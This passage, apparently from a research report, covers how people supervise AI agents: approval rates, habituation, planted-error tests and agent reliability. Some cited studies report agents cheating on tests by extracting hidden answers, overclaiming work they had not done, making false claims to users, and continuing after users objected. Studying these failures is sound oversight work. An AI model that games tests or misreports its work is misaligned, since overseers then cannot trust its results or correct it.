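Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval from 20% to over 40% as a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that the default settings contributed. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command, so new users started with manual approval by default. Some of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day if they had known about it.

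The mix of users could explain much of the rest. Between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. These heavy users may always have preferred automatic approval. Suppose they use it in 42% of sessions, casual users use it in 18%, and nobody's habits change. If one in ten new users is a heavy user, the average starts at about 20% and rises to 42% once only heavy users are left.

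The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could reflect closer monitoring or longer turns. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about twelve when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed in the same way, interruptions would have fallen from about 1% to 0.75% of actions. This is only a rough indication, because knowing a task well is different from having used the product for a long time. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

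Interruptions may also replace rejections, so a user could interrupt more often while intervening less overall. Suppose a new user sees five approval prompts per turn, rejects 3% of them and interrupts 5% of turns. She intervenes 0.2 times per turn (0.15 rejections plus 0.05 interruptions). If she switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns, she intervenes 0.09 times per turn.

Interventions by staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and the success rate on hard tasks rose over the same months. This makes earned confidence a more plausible explanation for the fall than habituation, which alone would not make the agent succeed more often, unless tasks were labeled successful because the user said nothing. But employees of the company that builds the agent are unusual users, and they may have learned to write better instructions.

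A change in tasks could have contributed. Among Claude Code users generally, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and fixing code probably takes more back-and-forth than writing a document. But the estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%, so the work did not simply become more trivial.

Fewer interventions are not necessarily a loss either. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, users' edits made some good plans worse.

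### Unused autonomy or eroding oversight

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Even the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes.

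Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and the agent may work much faster. The success rate is a more serious problem for the argument, because an agent that fails half the time may be worth using on a program the user can test and discard, but a traveller would be unwise to let it buy non-refundable tickets unsupervised. Turn length doesn't measure the agent's reliability or the stakes, so it can't establish under-reliance.

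*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that giving agents more autonomy makes people worse at supervising them. Frequent approval prompts tire users, who stop paying attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, users also lose practice and no longer follow the details. This leaves them poorly prepared for the rare failure in which they must intervene, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired users accept.

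If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a falling intervention rate may be a warning. They argue a position and report no new measurements. They draw on research into other kinds of automation and AI tools, and on developers' accounts of their own fatigue, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference makes supervision harder, but people might still learn to do it.

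Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend saving approvals for decisions that need human judgment. They disagree about whether users who approve fewer actions individually can still step in. The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that experienced users still watch the agent, because the interruption rate depends heavily on how long turns are.

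Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its API are irreversible, so skipping most checks may be sensible. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a workflow of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of containing at least one, which is some reason to check more often.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
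| Earned confidence | Users reject fewer good actions but still reject bad ones | Whether each action was right |
| Habituation | Users also reject fewer bad actions, especially late in long sessions | Planted errors, review times, position of each prompt in the session |
| Easier tasks | The trend disappears among tasks of equal difficulty | Difficulty ratings made before the agent starts |
| Changed defaults | Behaviour jumps when a setting changes, but only for affected users | Each user's settings, with dates |
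| Different mix of users | The trend disappears when researchers follow the same people | Individual histories, including people who quit |

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers with access to the logs could use this difference to test the effect of settings by comparing how interruptions changed in each group around that date. If interruptions rose only among users who had been switched to auto mode, the settings would be a likely cause of at least part of the February trend. Comparing changes would help to allow for lasting differences between the groups, but not for anything else that affected only one of them at the same time.

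Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs of fading attention that a log could capture. Review times may drop while approval rates stay the same, or fail to increase when the agent's actions become more complex. Users may disagree with the agent less as they tire, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know their review times count can also leave a prompt open longer without reading it.

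Short review times are ambiguous. A developer who approves a command in two seconds may not have read it, or she may have recognised it because she has seen it many times. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether she approves a harmful command just as quickly.

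## Whether users intervene at the right steps

An approval rate is much more informative when researchers know which actions the user should have stopped. Supervising an agent is then a detection task, like looking for tumours in X-rays. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring this way. A user can miss a problem because the interface doesn't show the relevant clue, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it.

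### Two users who approve 97%

Each action falls into one of four groups.

| | User stops it | User lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct pass |

Suppose Cara and Dev each review the same 100 actions, two of which are harmful, and each reject three. Cara rejects three harmless actions, while Dev rejects both harmful ones and one harmless one.

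| Measure | Formula | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Actions approved ÷ all actions | 97% | 97% |
| Recall (hit rate) | Hits ÷ harmful actions | 0/2 = 0% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Precision | Hits ÷ all rejections | 0/3 = 0% | 2/3 = 67% |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ harmless actions | 3/98 = 3.1% | 1/98 = 1.0% |
| Correct decisions | (Hits + correct passes) ÷ all actions | 95% | 99% |

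Blind approval again produces a high share of correct decisions. Someone who approved all 100 actions without reading them would score 98%, higher than Cara and only one percentage point below Dev.

A user can raise her recall by rejecting more of everything, so researchers need the false-alarm rate as well. Signal detection theory combines the two:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Someone who rejects harmful and harmless actions equally often has a d′ of zero. A user who catches 70% of harmful actions and rejects 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.81, and so does a user who catches 90% and rejects 30%. They are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but the second rejects actions more readily, which makes sense if a missed error does far more harm than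 a needless stop. Researchers can't compute d′ for Cara or Dev without an adjustment, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. This problem is common when there are only a few harmful actions.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses d′ for single recommendations, but there a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. For yes-or-no questions, its hit rate equals RAIR and its false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR.

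Precision depends on how common harmful actions are. If 34% of actions were harmful, a user who catches 70% of them and rejects 10% of the rest would have a precision of 78%. If only 1% were harmful, the same judgment would give her a precision of 7%. A precision figure from an experiment with many harmful actions therefore doesn't apply to everyday use.

Stopping an agent at a correct step is sometimes useful. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't specify a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw what the agent was doing. Others stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. If researchers count all these stops as false alarms, they will penalise sensible supervision, so they should record the reason for each stop.

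### Stopping in time

When the agent books the Lisbon trip, it records the wrong dates at step two and buys the ticket at step five. If the ticket is non-refundable, the traveller can prevent the loss by stopping the agent at step two, three or four. At step six she may diagnose the problem perfectly, but the money is gone. A measure of supervision should count that as a miss:

Timely recall = harmful errors stopped before the damage is irreversible ÷ all harmful errors

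Suppose the agent makes this mistake on ten trips. The traveller intervenes before the purchase on four, after the purchase on three, and not at all on the other three. Her recall is 70%, but her timely recall is 40%.

Users can catch an error in time by luck. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a web agent assumed that a family lived outside Washington State when it calculated the price of their aquarium passes. Two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

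Sometimes the user has no chance to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, describes agents that completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react, or without pausing for approval. A study of users should report such cases separately, because they reflect the agent's design and provide little evidence about the user's attention.

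A user can also object in time and still fail to stop the agent. In 25 of the 42 lower-autonomy incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classes as failed interventions, the agent continued or escalated after the user pushed back. Researchers should therefore record whether the user noticed the error, whether the user acted, and whether the agent stopped.

An early stop can be unnecessary if the agent would have repaired the error itself. Stopping an error that the agent usually fixes one step later counts as a hit but saves very little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 986 runs of agents that operated a computer through its graphical interface and 273 runs of web-browsing agents. It records where errors began, where recognition of them became observable, and whether the agent recovered. Researchers can use such records to compare when a user stopped an agent with what similar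 agents did when left alone.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Researchers often can't tell which of an agent's real actions were harmful, but they can plant a harmful one. Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

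Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% interval about 12% to 16%) rejected the command. The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The setting may have made the testers careless. They were not working on their own code or on real projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. The figure is good evidence that many people approve dangerous commands under these conditions, but weaker evidence of how many would do so at work.

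Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. Planting several commands at random points in each session would show whether individual testers become less attentive as they go.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often testers rejected safe prompts. If they rejected safe prompts at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, they couldn't tell the two apart. If they rejected 3%, the rate for all prompts in actual use, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is weak but better than guessing.

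The decline over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. If testers rejected 3% of safe prompts early on and 0.5% after 50 prompts, their d′ would be about 0.9 at both points. They would have become less willing to reject anything, but no worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. In that case, a reminder of the stakes might help more than a clearer display of each command.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which is some protection, but an independent replication that reported false alarms would be more convincing.

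Some evidence about false alarms comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers about 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs. Players caught 66.3% of threats on average. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. About four in ten of the players who caught every threat therefore blocked more than one in five safe commands.

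The game is not an academic study, and its results don't contradict Anthropic's. Its players were warned about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered one threat without warning. People probably look harder when they expect to find something, so experiments should plant errors only rarely. Players also missed fewer of the obviously destructive commands (11.7%) than of those that went beyond the task's scope, such as opening a file of stored passwords (35.0%).

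Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to test directly whether a user's judgment has degraded. Over several months, this could produce a score for each user, but it would require many planted errors. If a user catches three out of ten, the 95% interval for her recall runs from roughly 11% to 60%. The errors would also have to be harmless if approved, and users who knew about the test might learn to spot planted errors better than real ones.

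### Finding errors in finished work

Many people leave an agent running and check the result when they come back. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well this works in their final study. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished runs by a web agent that used GPT-5. The agent had answered questions such as how much a group would save by buying annual museum passes, and half of its answers were wrong.

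For four of the runs, participants saw the agent's original log, which included screenshots, a description of every action and a final summary. For the other four, they saw a redesigned display that added a checklist of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. The display also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence in the log. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per run. They then said whether the answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

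| Measure | Original log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35/48 = 73% | 37/48 = 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13/24 = 54% | 13/24 = 54% |
| Correct answers rejected | 2/24 = 8% | 0/24 = 0% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when rightly accepting an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

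The paper doesn't list how many errors people caught or how many correct answers they rejected, but both counts can be calculated from its averages. People caught no more errors with the new display. The four-point rise in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers, which could easily be chance. The time saved on errors that people caught could also be chance, since its 95% interval includes zero.

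The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original log, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one (3.64 compared with 5.05), so low confidence was a useful sign that they should look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. This evidence is weak, because only 11 errors went unnoticed in each condition and the 95% interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero.

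The checklist may be part of the reason. The researchers annotated it by hand, following the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. Participants also tended to check the parts where correctness was obvious, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

In the team's previous study, a simpler checklist had looked more promising than a flowchart. Participants caught a larger share of the wrong answers with the checklist without misjudging more of the correct ones. They misjudged none of the 12 correct answers with the checklist and one with the flowchart. With a third display, a text summary linked to evidence, they caught 52% of the wrong answers, less than with the checklist, and misjudged two correct ones. But the tasks differed between displays, and for some tasks the researchers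 also accepted "insufficient information" as a right answer.

Users who notice an error can't always fix it. In the first study, the agent guessed the aquarium's youth price in six runs because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between effort and detection among 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Researchers therefore can't substitute activity or confidence for recall.

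### How often to check

Checking every step takes a lot of time, but checking only at the end may mean redoing most of the work. A simple model gives a benchmark for checking at intervals between these extremes. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *q* the small probability that a step goes wrong, *r* the time needed to redo a step, and *k* the number of steps between checks.

One check every *k* steps costs *c*/*k* per step. A block of *k* steps contains an error with a probability of about *kq*. The error is about equally likely to occur at any step in the block, and the agent has to redo everything from there to the check, which is (*k* + 1)/2 steps on average. Dividing the expected cost by the *k* steps in the block gives *qr*(*k* + 1)/2 per step. The total is:

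Cost per step ≈ *c*/*k* + *qr*(*k* + 1)/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −*c*/*k*² + *qr*/2, equals zero:

Best *k* ≈ √(2*c*/(*qr*))

Suppose a check takes one minute, 5% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes two minutes. The best interval between checks is then √20, or about 4.5 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, minutes per step | Redoing, minutes per step | Total |
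|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Researchers can use this to measure whether someone supervises too much or too little. They calculate the best checking interval for the agent and score the user by how much more time she loses than she would at that interval. A user who checks every two steps loses an extra 0.15 minutes per step, as does one who checks every ten, so neither is far wrong. A user who checks every step loses an extra 0.60 minutes per step. If the agent made a quarter as many errors, the best interval would double.

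The formula is a simplification. It treats all steps as alike, counts only time, and assumes that every check reveals any error that is there. Users miss many errors, so suppose that each check reveals an existing error with probability *d*, independently of earlier checks. An undetected error then means *k* more steps to redo at every check that misses it, and the best interval becomes:

Best *k* ≈ √(2*cd*/(*qr*(2 − *d*)))

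A user who catches errors half the time should check about every three steps, while one with the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment should check nearly every step. But if frequent prompts make people less attentive, checking that often would lower the detection rate further, and no schedule of checks would work well.

An irreversible action needs its own check, even if the user already checks the agent's work on a regular schedule. Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket for 600 euros, there is a 10% chance that the booking is wrong, and the traveller would notice half of such errors. Checking before the purchase saves her an average of 30 euros, which is worth a minute of her time.

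### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller model after watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks. Participants usually followed the same sequence. They looked at the final result to confirm it. If it was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to diagnose where the first error occurred, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. In five of the 40 trials, participants missed an error.

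The model calculates the expected time to finish a task when the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + *P*(no error) × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i* + 1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *T*\* is the shortest expected time to finish the task from a given step. After an error, the calculation resumes from step *m* − 1 because the user has verified only the steps before the error, and the redone steps may fail again. The algorithm starts at the final step, which the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier step.

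Unlike the simple formula, this model includes the time spent looking for the error and lets each step have its own error rate. In a simulated task of 16 steps, four consecutive steps each succeeded 75% of the time, and the others 90% or 95%. The model scheduled checks closer together among the four unreliable steps.

In one version of that task, all steps are equally reliable, a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 10 and diagnosing one takes 3. When steps succeeded 99% of the time, the full model scheduled a single check at the end, and the simple formula gives a similar interval, with a check every 14 steps. When steps succeeded 70% of the time, the full model checked nearly every step, while the simple formula gives a check every 2.6 steps. The simple formula does worse at 70% because it assumes that errors are rare and leaves out diagnosis.

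Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model recommended them and once with a check only at the end. The recommended checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

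The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average because participants had fewer steps to think about.

The saving in everyday use could be smaller or larger. All the trials in the comparison contained an error. At the step reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. Other runs would contain several errors, which would make early checks more valuable. The agent's execution also took about 78% of the time in the study. A user who does something else while the agent works loses less time when steps are redone, so the best interval between checks is longer.

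The comparison also had only one alternative, checking at the end. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues' schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with checks at random steps. The number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when all steps are equally reliable. Their main results concern time and preference, so they don't show whether people miss fewer errors when they check more often.

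Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is not the only consideration, and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Participants also wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on tasks they considered easy, such as adding groceries to a cart. But the agent often failed at shopping, where its reliability per step was the lowest of the three tasks. Users who checked less often when a task looked easy would have checked the shopping too rarely.

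## Estimating the agent's reliability on a task

Whether a user checked too rarely, or should have delegated at all, depends on how often the agent gets the task right. Task reliability is the probability that the agent completes a given task correctly without help. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from runs whose results they have checked. If the estimate is wrong, they may call a sensible user over-reliant. There are three main ways to estimate task reliability.

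| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same task | Have the agent book the Lisbon trip 100 times on a simulated website | Gives little information about other trips |
| Average over similar tasks | Have it book 100 different conference trips | Depends on which trips count as similar |
| Predict from the task's features | Fit a model to past runs, using the number of bookings and countries | Misses features that nobody recorded |

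### 139 runs for one task

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) to either side. Solving for *n* gives:

Runs needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

For a success rate of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 runs.

| Success rate | Runs for ±10 points | Runs for ±5 points | Runs for ±2 points |
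|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, and someone has to check every result. A traveller who delegates two trips a month would need almost six years to collect 139 runs.

Researchers often use far fewer runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,200 runs across six models, five scenarios and two conditions, which left 20 runs for each combination. An agent that succeeded in 18 of 20 runs would have a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. In the earlier example, the agent booked 98 of its last 100 simple flights correctly, which still gives an interval from 93% to 99%. That interval includes the traveller's own success rate of 95%, so the record doesn't establish that the agent is better than she is at booking these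 flights.

Repeating each task more often also doesn't make up for testing too few tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds 98% of the time on half of all trips and 82% on the other half, for an average of 90%. Running 140 different trips once each gives a margin of error of about five points, while running seven trips 20 times each gives nearly eight, because those seven may include too many hard trips or too many easy ones. If every participant in a study delegates the same trip, however, researchers should repeat that trip.

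### Which tasks count as similar

An evaluator who uses the agent's average score on other tasks can mislabel a user's choice if those tasks differ from the user's. For example, on a benchmark of 900 simple flights and 100 four-country rail tours like those in the earlier examples, the agent would score 92%.

| Task | Agent on this kind of task | Agent's benchmark average | Traveller | Who looks better, by the average | Who is better |
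|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flight | 98% | 92% | 95% | Traveller | Agent |
| Rail tour | 40% | 92% | 80% | Agent | Traveller |

Researchers who judged her by the benchmark average would wrongly call her over-reliant for delegating the flight and wrongly approve of her delegating the tour.

Real averages can hide differences this large. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions because of Anthropic's protective policies. The testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the combined system scored 75.14% overall. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the overall score only to 74.92%, but lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The 55.56% score is the better estimate of reliability for someone who delegates such a question to Claude Fable 5 without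 the second model.

It is tempting to define the comparison class very narrowly, but a narrow class contains few past runs. A common compromise is to pull the narrow estimate towards a broader average:

Estimate = (successes in the narrow class + *m* × broad success rate) ÷ (runs in the narrow class + *m*)

Here *m* is the number of runs that the broad average should count for. If the broad average is 92%, *m* is 10, and the agent has booked four of ten rail tours correctly, the estimate is 66%. After 40 successes in 100 tours, it falls to 45%. The 66% is much too high because simple flights dominate the broad average, so an average over trips with several connections would be a better starting point.

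Researchers should define the class by features that someone could know before the agent starts, which rules out a class like "tours on which a train was cancelled". The researcher and the user may also know different things. In the earlier example, the agent's reliability on simple flights was 50% on the day after the airline redesigned its booking page, but a researcher who judges the traveller by what she could have known should use the 98% figure.

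### Task types from preference votes

An algorithm can also define the classes. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, used data from Chatbot Arena, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Software converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into 30 task types. Gu then calculated two figures for each type:

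Win rate = comparisons the model won ÷ comparisons the model took part in

Tie rate = tied comparisons ÷ all comparisons

If a model won 110 of 200 comparisons about travel planning, lost 50 and tied 40, its win rate for that type of task would be 55%.

In Gu's proposed system, the user sees which type the software has assigned to her request and can change it. The system then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a threshold, it takes extra precautions, such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

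Gu found that knowing the task type helped predict which model would win a comparison, which supports estimating reliability separately for different kinds of task. However, 256 of the 326 inputs to this prediction described the difference between the two answers, which a user doesn't have when she decides whether to delegate. The prediction's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work before the user delegates.

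A win rate also measures how often voters prefer a model's answer, not how often the model succeeds. If two models both plan a trip for the wrong week, voters may still prefer one of them. If both are right 98% of the time, voters may call most comparisons a tie, which lowers both win rates and makes an easy task look risky. Voters also judge answers to single prompts, not workflows. Researchers could keep Gu's task types and replace the votes with checked results, but 139 runs for each of 30 types would take 4,170 runs per model.

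### Cheating and three estimates for one model

The estimate also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which relates success to one feature of a task, how long it would take a person. A horizon of ten hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

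GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies each result to an invented task that would take a person 24 hours, using a simple curve for illustration:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ horizon)

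| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Chance of success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 32% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 75% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 92% |

If only success rates matter, a user who would succeed 60% of the time should do the task herself if she relies on METR's standard method, and delegate it if she relies on either of the other two. METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Even under the standard method, the interval for the horizon corresponds to a 17% to 63% chance of success on the illustrative curve.

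Counting cheating as failure is usually the best way to measure reliance. A user who wants working software has no use for a program that only passes the test, and her own task may not have a hidden answer to extract. This method may underestimate what the model could do if it attempted those tasks without cheating. Excluding attempts that involve cheating isn't a good way to measure that ability, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so the cheating rate in a test may not match the rate in everyday use.

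An agent's report that it succeeded can't replace checking its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which agents reviewed collections of files. The agents covered more of the material when the instructions required them to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but they still gave misleading reports of reviews they hadn't completed.

### Success before and after correction

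Researchers also need to record success before anyone corrects the agent's work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates raw success, the share of outputs that are right before correction, from corrected success, the share that are right afterwards. If reviewers fix a share *c* of the errors:

Corrected success = raw success + (1 − raw success) × *c*

In Azevedo's example, raw success is 66.7% and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so corrected success is 90%. Azevedo calls the ratio of corrected to raw success the masking index, which here is 1.35. A manager who saw only the 90% might decide that the agent no longer needed reviewers, but without them a third of its outputs would be wrong.

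An agent's raw success rate also determines how much of its output people must review to reach a target success rate after corrections. Azevedo calculates that if an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, they must review at least 85% of its outputs to reach 80% corrected success. The paper's broader theory rests on simulations, but these calculations need only arithmetic.

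Researchers could estimate raw success from corrected success, but the result depends heavily on the catch rate. If corrected success is 90%, raw success is 80% when reviewers catch half of the errors and 50% when they catch four-fifths. Saving the agent's output before reviewers change it is safer.

The agent's reliability is harder to estimate in a workflow, because once the user steps in, nobody sees what the agent would have done alone. Suppose a company has logs of 100 bookings. Users intervened in 20, and 18 of those ended up correct. Of the other 80, 76 were correct.

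| Treatment of the 20 bookings with an intervention | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| Use their final results | 94/100 = 94% |
| Leave them out | 76/80 = 95% |
| Count them all as failures | 76/100 = 76% |
| Rerun them without the user, with six successes | 82/100 = 82% |

Leaving out runs in which the user intervened gives the highest reliability estimate, because users tend to step in when something is going wrong. Counting all of these runs as failures underestimates reliability if the agent would have corrected some errors itself. Rerunning them in a simulated environment is the best option, though it can be expensive.

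Human correction can also turn a correct result into a wrong one. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents whose users wrongly accuse them of mistakes. In one case, a user claimed an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, 0.92 was the approved rate and only an external feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol had the file changed to 0.88 anyway and told the user that the file now matched the live rate. A log containing only the final file would show a failure, although the agent's work was correct until the user intervened.

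### DELEGATE-52

Simulations without users avoid this problem. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how well models preserve documents over a long series of edits. It has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The paper tests 19 models.

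The benchmark needs no answer key because every edit comes with an instruction to undo it. A model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result will have the same content as the original. Each test has ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, and the model starts every interaction with no memory of the previous one. A program scores how much of the original content survives. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

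| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 79.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost about 25% of document content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. These averages don't measure task reliability. About 80% of the total loss came from critical failures, which are round trips that lower the score by at least ten points, so many runs stayed nearly intact while others lost a lot. Gemini's average score was 80.9, but only 62% of its runs avoided a critical failure. The 62% is closer to the probability that a user would get a usable document back, though it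 may be too high because smaller errors can matter too.

An agent's reliability also depends on the number of interactions. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so its score after 20 interactions is a poor guide for someone who wants a single edit. Laban and colleagues warn that short tests can also be misleading, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1) but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Still, the three best models after two interactions were also the three best after 20.

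DELEGATE-52 also shows how much a reliability estimate depends on the comparison class. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met this standard, but Gemini, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, finishing at 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and at 59.9 with documents ten times as long.

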